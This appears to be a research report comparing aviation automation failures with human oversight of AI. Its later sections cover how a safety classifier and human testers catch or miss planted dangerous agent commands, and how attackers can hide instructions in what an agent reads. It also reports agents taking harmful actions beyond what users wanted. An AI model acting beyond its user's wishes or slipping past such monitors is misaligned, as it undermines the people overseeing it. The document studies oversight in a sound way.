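The cockpit also made the situation harder to understand. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low to be valid, although the plane was still stalled, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The Airbus's two sidesticks don't move together, so it was hard for each copilot to see what the other was doing. The flight director kept disappearing and reappearing, and the BEA thought its steering instructions might have encouraged the pilot to pull up.

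Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that the main job of human factors is to specify how a system shows its state and behaviour to the people using it. On this view, even an attentive crew can be out of the loop because the cockpit doesn't show them what they need to know. This explanation fits the last three minutes of the flight better than the first 46 seconds, when the plane was still flying and the speed had come back on one display.

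The official list of causes is consistent with all of these explanations. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), it begins with the inconsistent airspeeds and then includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path." The accident is strong evidence that a sudden handover can end in disaster even when people notice it at once, but much weaker evidence about how much the autopilot's long spell in control contributed, compared with poor training or confusing warnings.

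### Failures that nobody noticed

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a navigation failure for a day and a half. The ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and currents. It signaled the change with a brief chirp and small letters on its display, and the autopilot kept steering by the estimated position.

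About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, roughly 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, as well as poor training and design.

The officers had been plotting the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the same GPS unit. They could have compared it with the position from another radio navigation system on board. One officer also mistook the radar echo of a buoy marking a wreck for the buoy he was expecting. Another failed to see the next buoy but told the captain that he had seen it.

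This is a clearer case of automation complacency than most accidents, because there is a reasonable standard for what the officers should have done. They should have compared two independent positions, which takes about a minute, because a ship full of passengers was at risk. The equipment had worked well for years, which is when the theory predicts that people will stop checking. But a loud and persistent alarm would probably have prevented the accident even with the same officers, so the design was also at fault.

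In the second case, the person had only a few seconds to react. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour at night on a lit street. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

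The sensors on Uber's car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking it was allowed to do could not prevent the crash. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in such an emergency and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

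The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. An alert driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop in about 60 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her more slowly.

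The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and faulted Uber for not doing enough to prevent it. Distraction alone doesn't prove complacency, because people also look at their phones in ordinary cars, but automation does seem to make distraction more likely. *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Highly Automated Driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, concludes that highly automated driving lets drivers turn to other tasks in a way that adaptive cruise control alone doesn't, and that drivers who do so have worse situation awareness than in manual driving.

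Watching the car less closely can't have been sensible in Tempe. Uber was testing it because the software was unfinished, so everyone involved should have expected failures, and an error could kill someone. But the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a route it had already completed once that evening, so it may have looked very reliable to the driver.

The automation in the takeover experiments broke down suddenly, but on the ship and in the car it kept running as usual, so nobody knew they needed to take over. Skill at the controls would have made no difference until someone noticed the problem.

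### The takeovers that nobody investigates

Accident reports can show how a takeover goes wrong, but not how often. Air France crews had reported nine temporary losses of airspeed readings on A330s and A340s in the year or so before flight 447. After the crash, the airline found six more that nobody had reported. All of those planes landed safely. If investigators had studied only flight 447, they might have thought that crews couldn't cope with this failure, when most did.

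Counting accidents that involve automation doesn't show whether it affects how well crews cope with failures, because automation is in use most of the time. Suppose the autopilot is on for 95% of cruising hours, that instruments fail equally often whether it is on or off, and that crews lose control after one failure in 10,000 in both cases. Then 95% of the resulting crashes would begin with the autopilot on, even though it made no difference to how well crews coped.

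An airline could get a better answer from the data its planes record on every flight. It could find every unexpected autopilot disconnection and compare how well crews held altitude and speed after long and short spells on autopilot. Crews don't choose at random when to use the autopilot, so this comparison would be less conclusive than an experiment, but it would include the times crews took over successfully.

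## If overseers get worse, why did flying get safer?

Flying can get safer while pilots get worse at handling failures, as long as failures become rarer fast enough. The accident rate depends both on how often something goes wrong and on how often the crew fails to correct it, so a falling rate doesn't show that crews are handling failures better. Engine malfunctions are one of the few cases with data on both, and crews seem to have got worse at handling them about as fast as engines got more reliable.

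### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk that a passenger on a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident or an attack. MIT News lists their results in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
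| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Fatal accidents have become rarer too. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the rate per flight fell 60% from 2006–2015 to 2016–2025. There were 31 fatal accidents in the second decade. The airline trade body IATA (2026), which also counts propeller planes, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

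We can learn little from a single year's accident count. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, while ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counted four, partly because it includes only scheduled flights.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations, each with more automation than the last. The rates below are ten-year averages.

| Generation | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
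|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 1952) | Early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 (from 1964) | More elaborate autopilots and automatic thrust | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 (from 1980) | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 (from 1988) | Fly-by-wire, in which computers can limit what the pilot's controls do | 0.04 | 2025 |

Airbus and Boeing leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because its cause is still unclassified. Counting it would raise the newest generation's rate to only about 0.05.

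### Why the record doesn't isolate automation

Most of the table compares different decades, and much besides automation changed between them, so those comparisons don't isolate automation's effect on safety. Only the last two generations cover the same ten years, and in that period the newer jets' rate is roughly a third of the older ones'.

Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Older jets often carry cargo, as Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) notes, so they fly different routes and schedules. Two of the three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved cargo jets more than 30 years old. One lost an engine from its wing during takeoff, which had little to do with cockpit automation.

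Boeing's figures make the difference between generations look smaller. The 737s that entered service in the late 1990s, which belong to the third generation, have had about 0.08 fatal accidents per million flights that also destroyed the plane. The original fly-by-wire A320 family has had about 0.07. But these are lifetime rates, and the A320 started flying about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous, which may hide some of its advantage. (Both companies also have planes to sell.)

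An airline's home country seems to matter more to safety than the generation of its planes. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three tiers by safety record. In 2018–2022, passengers in the bottom tier were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the top tier. Sorting this way guarantees some gap, but this one is very large. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so cockpit automation probably explains little of the difference. IATA reports 0.98 accidents of all kinds per million flights at airlines on its safety-audit registry, compared with 2.55 at others, though well-run airlines may be more likely to seek an audit.

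Safety can also improve faster than airlines replace their planes. Barnett (2019) reports that the risk of death per flight in the United States fell by 95% between 1994–1996 and 2007–2015, more than the 80% the regulator had aimed for. The three-year baseline is short, so a few bad crashes could have inflated it. Still, airlines keep many jets for decades, so new planes are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

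We can't learn much by comparing parts of a flight, either. Boeing estimates that cruising takes 57% of a typical 90-minute flight but accounts for 10% of fatal accidents, whereas landing takes 1% of the time and accounts for 35%. Autopilots do most of the flying in cruise, but a cruising plane is also miles above the ground, with little to hit, so automation may not be the reason cruising is safer.

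Automation is surely part of the reason. Terrain-warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly into the ground, and Airbus reports that such crashes were 87% rarer in third-generation jets than in second-generation ones. It also reports that fatal losses of control were 91% rarer in fly-by-wire jets than in third-generation ones.

These systems reverse the roles Bainbridge described, because the machine checks the pilot. A terrain warning helps most when the pilot has stopped watching the altitude. So such systems can make flights safer without making anyone better at monitoring, and they might even make pilots worse at it.

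Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Barnett also suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of regulators and investigators. But in their study, he and Reig Torra focused on measuring the trend and didn't try to separate its causes.

### How rarer failures can outweigh worse detection

Let p be the share of tasks on which a machine fails, and d the share of those failures that the overseer catches in time to prevent harm. The overseer misses the remaining share, 1 − d, so the number of uncaught failures per task is

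p(1 − d).

The table applies this to three imaginary machines that each do 10,000 tasks. The detection rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how detection changes over such a wide range of reliability.

| Failure rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Failures | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 1% | 33% | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

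The overseer of the most reliable machine catches only one failure in twenty, yet far fewer failures get through than with the least reliable machine. The decline in detection still does harm, because the two better machines would have left only 20 and 2 failures uncaught if their overseers had kept catching 80%. This doesn't show whether the extra watching would be worth a person's time.

A large enough improvement in the machine always outweighs a decline in oversight, because the worst an overseer can do is catch no failures. With the first machine, 2% of tasks end in an uncaught failure (10% × 20%). If a new machine fails on fewer than 2% of tasks, fewer failures get through even if the overseer catches none of them.

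To prove this in general, suppose the failure rate falls from p₀ to p₁ while the detection rate changes from d₀ to d₁. The new number of uncaught failures, divided by the old number, is

p₁(1 − d₁) / [p₀(1 − d₀)].

Since d₁ can't be below 0, 1 − d₁ can't be above 1. The ratio is therefore at most

(p₁ / p₀) × 1 / (1 − d₀).

If d₀ is 80%, the second term is 5, because the miss rate can rise only from 20% to 100%. So a machine that fails less than a fifth as often as its predecessor will always leave fewer failures uncaught.

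With smaller improvements, the result depends on how much worse the overseer gets. A machine that fails on 5% of tasks instead of 10% leaves more failures uncaught if the overseer's detection rate drops below 60%.

How much more reliable the machine must become to guarantee fewer uncaught failures also depends on how good the overseer was to begin with. Someone who caught half of all failures can at worst become twice as likely to miss one. For someone who caught 99.5%, the miss rate could rise 200-fold, so the machine would have to become more than 200 times as reliable to guarantee an improvement.

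All of this assumes that the number of tasks stays the same and that failures do no more harm than before. Suppose the number of tasks grows by a factor of v and the average harm from an uncaught failure grows by a factor of s. Starting from 80% detection, the failure rate must fall by a factor of more than 5vs to guarantee less total harm.

By Airbus's count, commercial jets made about 11.2 million flights in 1985 and 35.2 million in 2025, roughly 3.1 times as many. If the harm per failure stayed the same, the failure rate would have to fall nearly 16-fold for the guarantee to hold. (With AI, both volume and stakes could grow much faster than this.)

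The average harm per accident can also change a lot. ICAO counted 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

Failures may also become harder to spot as machines improve, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first. The detection rate would then fall even if the overseer stayed as alert as ever. The bound would still hold, since it allows for any fall in detection, whatever the reason. It fails only if the remaining failures also do enough extra harm.

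### Did pilots get worse at handling engine trouble?

Jet engines have become far more reliable. In the 1960s, crews shut down an engine in flight about 40 times per 100,000 flight hours. For current engines the figure is below 1, according to SKYbrary's *Engine Failure During Takeoff*.

*Indications of Propulsion System Malfunctions*, a 2007 FAA study, reports that accidents in which an engine malfunctioned and the crew did the wrong thing had happened at an essentially constant rate per flight for many years, even though engines had improved significantly over the previous two decades. If crews had kept responding as well as before, these accidents should have become much rarer. This worried manufacturers enough that their US and European trade associations, AIA and AECMA, ran a joint project on the problem in the 1990s.

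Crews usually notice a failing engine, so the relevant d is the share of malfunctions they handle correctly. According to the study, malfunctions occur about once per 20,000 flights, and crews responded wrongly to one about once per 4 million flights between 1958 and 1995. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that crews mishandle very roughly 1 malfunction in 200, which makes d about 99.5%.

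The bound is least reassuring in this situation. Suppose malfunctions became five times rarer while the share that crews handled correctly fell from 99.9% to 99.5%. Crews would still look excellent, but they would mishandle five times as large a share of malfunctions, which would cancel out the whole improvement in the engines.

Lack of experience is a plausible reason. GE Aerospace, which has a commercial interest in the claim, calculated that a pilot flying 900 hours a year with two of its most reliable CFM56 engines would see one in-flight shutdown every 185 years.

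There are other possible explanations. The malfunctions that remain may be more confusing than the ones engineers eliminated. And with only two or three cases a year in which a crew responds wrongly to a malfunction, a fair amount of change could still look "essentially constant". A 2021 FAA review found that operational problems, including crews' responses to engine malfunctions, drove the remaining engine-related risk in mature fleets, particularly outside the main US airlines. So the problem may lie more with smaller operators than with airline pilots in general.

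Even so, the engine data are probably the best evidence from real flights that crews can respond worse to failures as their equipment improves. Flying as a whole became safer because other risks fell, and because engine failures rarely hurt anyone when crews handle them properly.

### The institutions behind the record

A regulator has to certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. The usual target for the most catastrophic failures is no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test this directly, because a hundred planes flying day and night would take more than 1,100 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers calculate the failure rate instead. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technology, argues that such calculations can't work in principle, although aviation's record suggests they have been accurate in practice.

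Much of the calculation rests on redundancy, or having a backup for anything important. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if even 1% of failures disable both parts at once, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Ice apparently disabled the airspeed probes on Air France 447 at the same time. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that regulators predict the benefits of redundancy imperfectly because of how they think about it.

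An overseer is also a kind of backup and needs the same independence. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* lacked that independence when they relied on the GPS unit.

Certification and redundancy keep p low, while simulator checks are meant to stop d from falling. In these checks, airline pilots regularly have to show that they can handle emergencies they may never meet in the air. The engine data and Casner's tests with faulty instruments suggest that the checks work only partly. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together the FAA and the industry, produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations on modern cockpits. One of its themes, according to SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, was concern that pilots' knowledge and skills were deteriorating. Airlines were then in the middle of their safest decade up to that point, which is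 consistent with the formula.

When a plane crashes, investigators try to find out why, so that designers and airlines can prevent a repeat. After an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in Japan in 1994, for example, the FAA (1996) studied how crews interacted with automation across the then-current generation of airliners, not just on the A300. But IATA found that states completed only 63% of the investigation reports for accidents in 2019–2023 in line with their obligations. Regional rates ranged from 81% in the former Soviet region to 19% in Africa.

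Investigators also have fewer crashes to learn from as flying gets safer. Near misses then become a valuable source of lessons, according to a review on LSE Blogs of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*. But they help only if people report them, which Air France crews didn't always do before flight 447.

Regulators have also let airlines rely on new technology gradually. Twin-engine jets once had to stay close to an airport in case an engine failed. According to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*, the FAA began allowing suitably prepared ones to fly up to 120 minutes from the nearest diversion airport in 1985. The first such flight, a TWA Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris, carried FAA observers and a specially trained crew. An aircraft type needs a better record to fly farther from land. AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* gives limits that tighten from five engine shutdowns per 100,000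 flight hours to two.

This approach keeps v small while p is uncertain, but it requires a lot of operating experience. To be 95% confident that the shutdown rate is below 2 per 100,000 hours, a regulator would need about 150,000 hours without a shutdown. A busy fleet can accumulate those hours fairly quickly, provided the engines don't change much in the meantime.

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that the practices that make jetliners reliable are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people assume. That seems plausible, because few other industries combine designs that change so slowly with as much closely recorded use as aviation gets from tens of millions of flights a year. Aviation could also become less safe. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future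 of Aviation Safety*, Downer called it ominous that such a simple and preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance could endanger a flight. One incident is weak evidence of a decline, but fatal accidents are now so rare that a decline would take years to show up in their rate.

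## Does the pattern appear when people oversee AI?

People who oversee AI miss many of its failures. Doctors often follow an AI's wrong advice, and in the largest experiment on agents, people approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands. Bainbridge's argument also implies that oversight gets worse as the machine gets better, but very few studies have compared a better AI with a worse one.

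Checking advice also differs from supervising an agent. Someone checking advice usually gets a recommendation about one case, such as a scan, and then decides. An agent takes many actions in a row, and its overseer may look at only some of them.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

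When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

The right suggestions presumably helped, so part of this gap comes from losing good advice rather than getting bad advice. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how people do without advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. There seem to have been only three readers at each experience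 level, so the difference between levels could be largely due to who took part.

The AI's errors in that comparison were false alarms, which are easier to check than misses, and this may be why the experts resisted them.

In a larger simulation, 223 health professionals made diagnoses. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice helped them greatly, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it. People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to the same review.

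*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, tested whether doctors trained in using AI are still misled by its mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial's 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower.

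The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to make doctors reliable checkers. AI-Rx concludes that this isn't an education problem, but the trial can't show that because everyone in it had taken the course. Doctors without the training might have done even worse.

Doctors sometimes follow wrong advice even when they have read the evidence correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and chose what to do next while seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee had classified the image correctly, the trainee changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. These trainees seem to have doubted their own judgement or been reluctant to act against the AI's, rather than overlooked something in the image.

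Most of these studies show doctors a lot of wrong advice in a short time, on cases where no real patient can be harmed. The evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A computer program could barely tell the two sets apart, and they didn't differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. So the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

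Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed fictitious patients, some with access to a language model. Those with access scored 76%, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. If the doctors with access had automatically deferred to the model, they would have scored much higher.

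### Do people check better advice less?

These studies don't show whether people check a better AI less carefully. The ChatGPT trial compared error-free suggestions with flawed ones, but doctors who got error-free suggestions had no errors to catch, so it shows only how much harm the errors did. The best-known experiment on the question is an older one, Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which paid 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international maths test, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

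Some recruiters worked alone. The others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate theirs was. They also practiced with the AI on eight applications and got feedback after each decision. The table gives his estimates for the 32 applications that counted.

| AI's reliability | Recruiters agreed with the AI | Recruiters were right | Time per application |
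|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53.1% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.9% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. But those with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI may therefore have made recruiters work harder, rather than the better AI making them less attentive.

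Dell'Acqua's study provides only weak evidence for its conclusion that a worse AI can produce better decisions. The two groups of recruiters were right about equally often (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was close to significant only on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises two further objections. The instructions said the 85% AI had done "very well" and the 75% AI only "well", so this wording, rather than the percentage, might explain the result. He also points out that the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had left it alone. He thinks people should stay out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

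Dell'Acqua doesn't report how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught, but his estimates imply a figure. Let a be the AI's reliability and d the share of its errors that recruiters overruled. Recruiters are right when they accept a right recommendation or overrule a wrong one. They agree with the AI when they accept any recommendation, right or wrong. So the share of applications they got right, minus the share on which they agreed with the AI, is

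(1 − a)(2d − 1).

For the 85% AI, the difference is 0.744 − 0.739 = 0.005, which means recruiters caught about 52% of its errors (d). For the 75% AI, it is 0.754 − 0.531 = 0.223, which means they caught about 95%. Recruiters also overruled about 22% of the better AI's correct recommendations and 31% of the weaker one's, which is why catching errors did so little for their overall accuracy.

Taken literally, this is a large effect in the direction Bainbridge's argument predicts. But 95% is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own. The weaker AI may have made many obvious mistakes, while the better AI may have failed mostly on close calls. The detection rate would then fall even if recruiters checked both AIs' recommendations equally carefully. The rate probably did fall, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from less careful checking.

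The recruiters who used the near-perfect AI overruled it 15% of the time, although their instructions said it was almost always right, and they would have done better if they had accepted its output without checking.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, by default it asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

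A high approval rate doesn't by itself show approval fatigue. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to slip in a command they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

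Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The breakdown below follows from Anthropic's figures.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have stopped almost no commands that the classifier missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the classifier needed a backup. The same lack of independence makes redundancy less effective in aircraft.

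Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but so could a vigilance decrement or people learning to expect harmless requests. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people and might not reflect a change in anyone's behavior. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading gets through more requests than someone who studies each one, so the testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been the least careful from the start. Longer sessions may also have involved different work.

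The testers' situation was artificial too. The code wasn't theirs, and they lost nothing if a command wiped it, which should make them less careful than a programmer working on her own project. But they also knew they were in a study, which should make them more careful. The first effect seems likely to be larger, so 13.6% is probably too low for people protecting something they care about. The figure for those people would still have to be several times higher to match the classifier's.

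The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It did somewhat worse on real misbehaviour than on the planted commands, missing 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

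A user who knows what she asked for should be good at catching those errors, if she reads the request. Anthropic says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The study with paid testers measured how people ordinarily review commands, so it doesn't show how well a careful reviewer would do.

Anthropic published the results while making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the classifier can resist attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads.

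Evidence from real work suggests the same. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users chose between the two methods, and may have chosen differently for riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would differ if the safety systems flagged one kind of session more readily than the other.

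### Checking an agent's finished work

A programmer can ignore the individual commands and still review the code at the end. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how well people do this. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two (a visible failure), and was wrong but passed the checks in the other two (a silent failure). The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right.

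Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about equally confident when they had found the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them how sure they were.

Programmers who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but this is direct evidence that people who can do the work are better at finding a machine's errors in it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

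Most of the people who missed a defect had tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the automatic checks, such as trying an example of their own or asking the agent to look again. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those the participants didn't understand the evidence.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily expose this defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants caught it in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the code treated two classes as overlapping if one began exactly when the other ended, and participants caught that defect in 1 of 12 cases.

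So complacency explains only part of the result. Some participants did too little, such as P24, who told the researchers that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need much effort. Others made an effort but tested the wrong thing, and telling them to pay more attention might not have helped much.

The study also examined whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's idea that noticing a failure makes people check more for a while.

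The effect looks implausibly strong, though. Participants who encountered the silent defect before the visible failure in that round fixed it 39% of the time. If a warning simply wore off, the rate should return to about 39%, not drop to 9%. The 9% comes from only six people, and some of the drop is probably chance. Across all the silent defects, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

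Four of the agent's six pieces of code were wrong, so it was far less reliable than any tool a programmer would normally use. Participants still missed most of the silent defects. As in the original three-task experiment, a poor record didn't guarantee that people checked carefully, at least within a single session.

Before the experiment, the same researchers had interviewed 12 regular AI users, and some described the effect Bainbridge's argument predicts. One told them, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when little was at stake, which may well be sensible. Several did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

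### Has oversight disappeared or moved?

Approving each command is only one way to supervise an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports four others, based on interviews with developers: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. If experienced users stop reading requests because they have switched to a better method, a low detection rate on requests would understate how well they supervise the agent.

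The main evidence for such a switch is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

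Anthropic interprets the data as showing that beginners approve actions one by one, while experienced users watch and step in when needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes from the data that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* questions this interpretation, noting that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene. This is a weak objection, because most turns probably need no intervention.

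A better objection is that someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who lets it run can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose a beginner gets two requests per turn, refuses 3% of requests, and also interrupts 5% of turns. She refuses something in about 6% of turns, so in total she steps in about as often as an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns, or slightly more often. So experienced users can interrupt more often than beginners without stepping in more often overall.

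Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In the breakdown that The Decoder reproduces, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because they had enough help to go on or wanted to take the next step themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably differ from those who give up after ten. Still, users who interrupt more often must be looking at the screen at least some of the time.

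The agent does some of the oversight itself. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it makes a mistake without detecting it.

Some Anthropic staff also intervened less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is one of the few comparisons of how people oversee an AI before and after it improves. It doesn't show whether the staff were checking less, because people also intervene less when there is less to correct.

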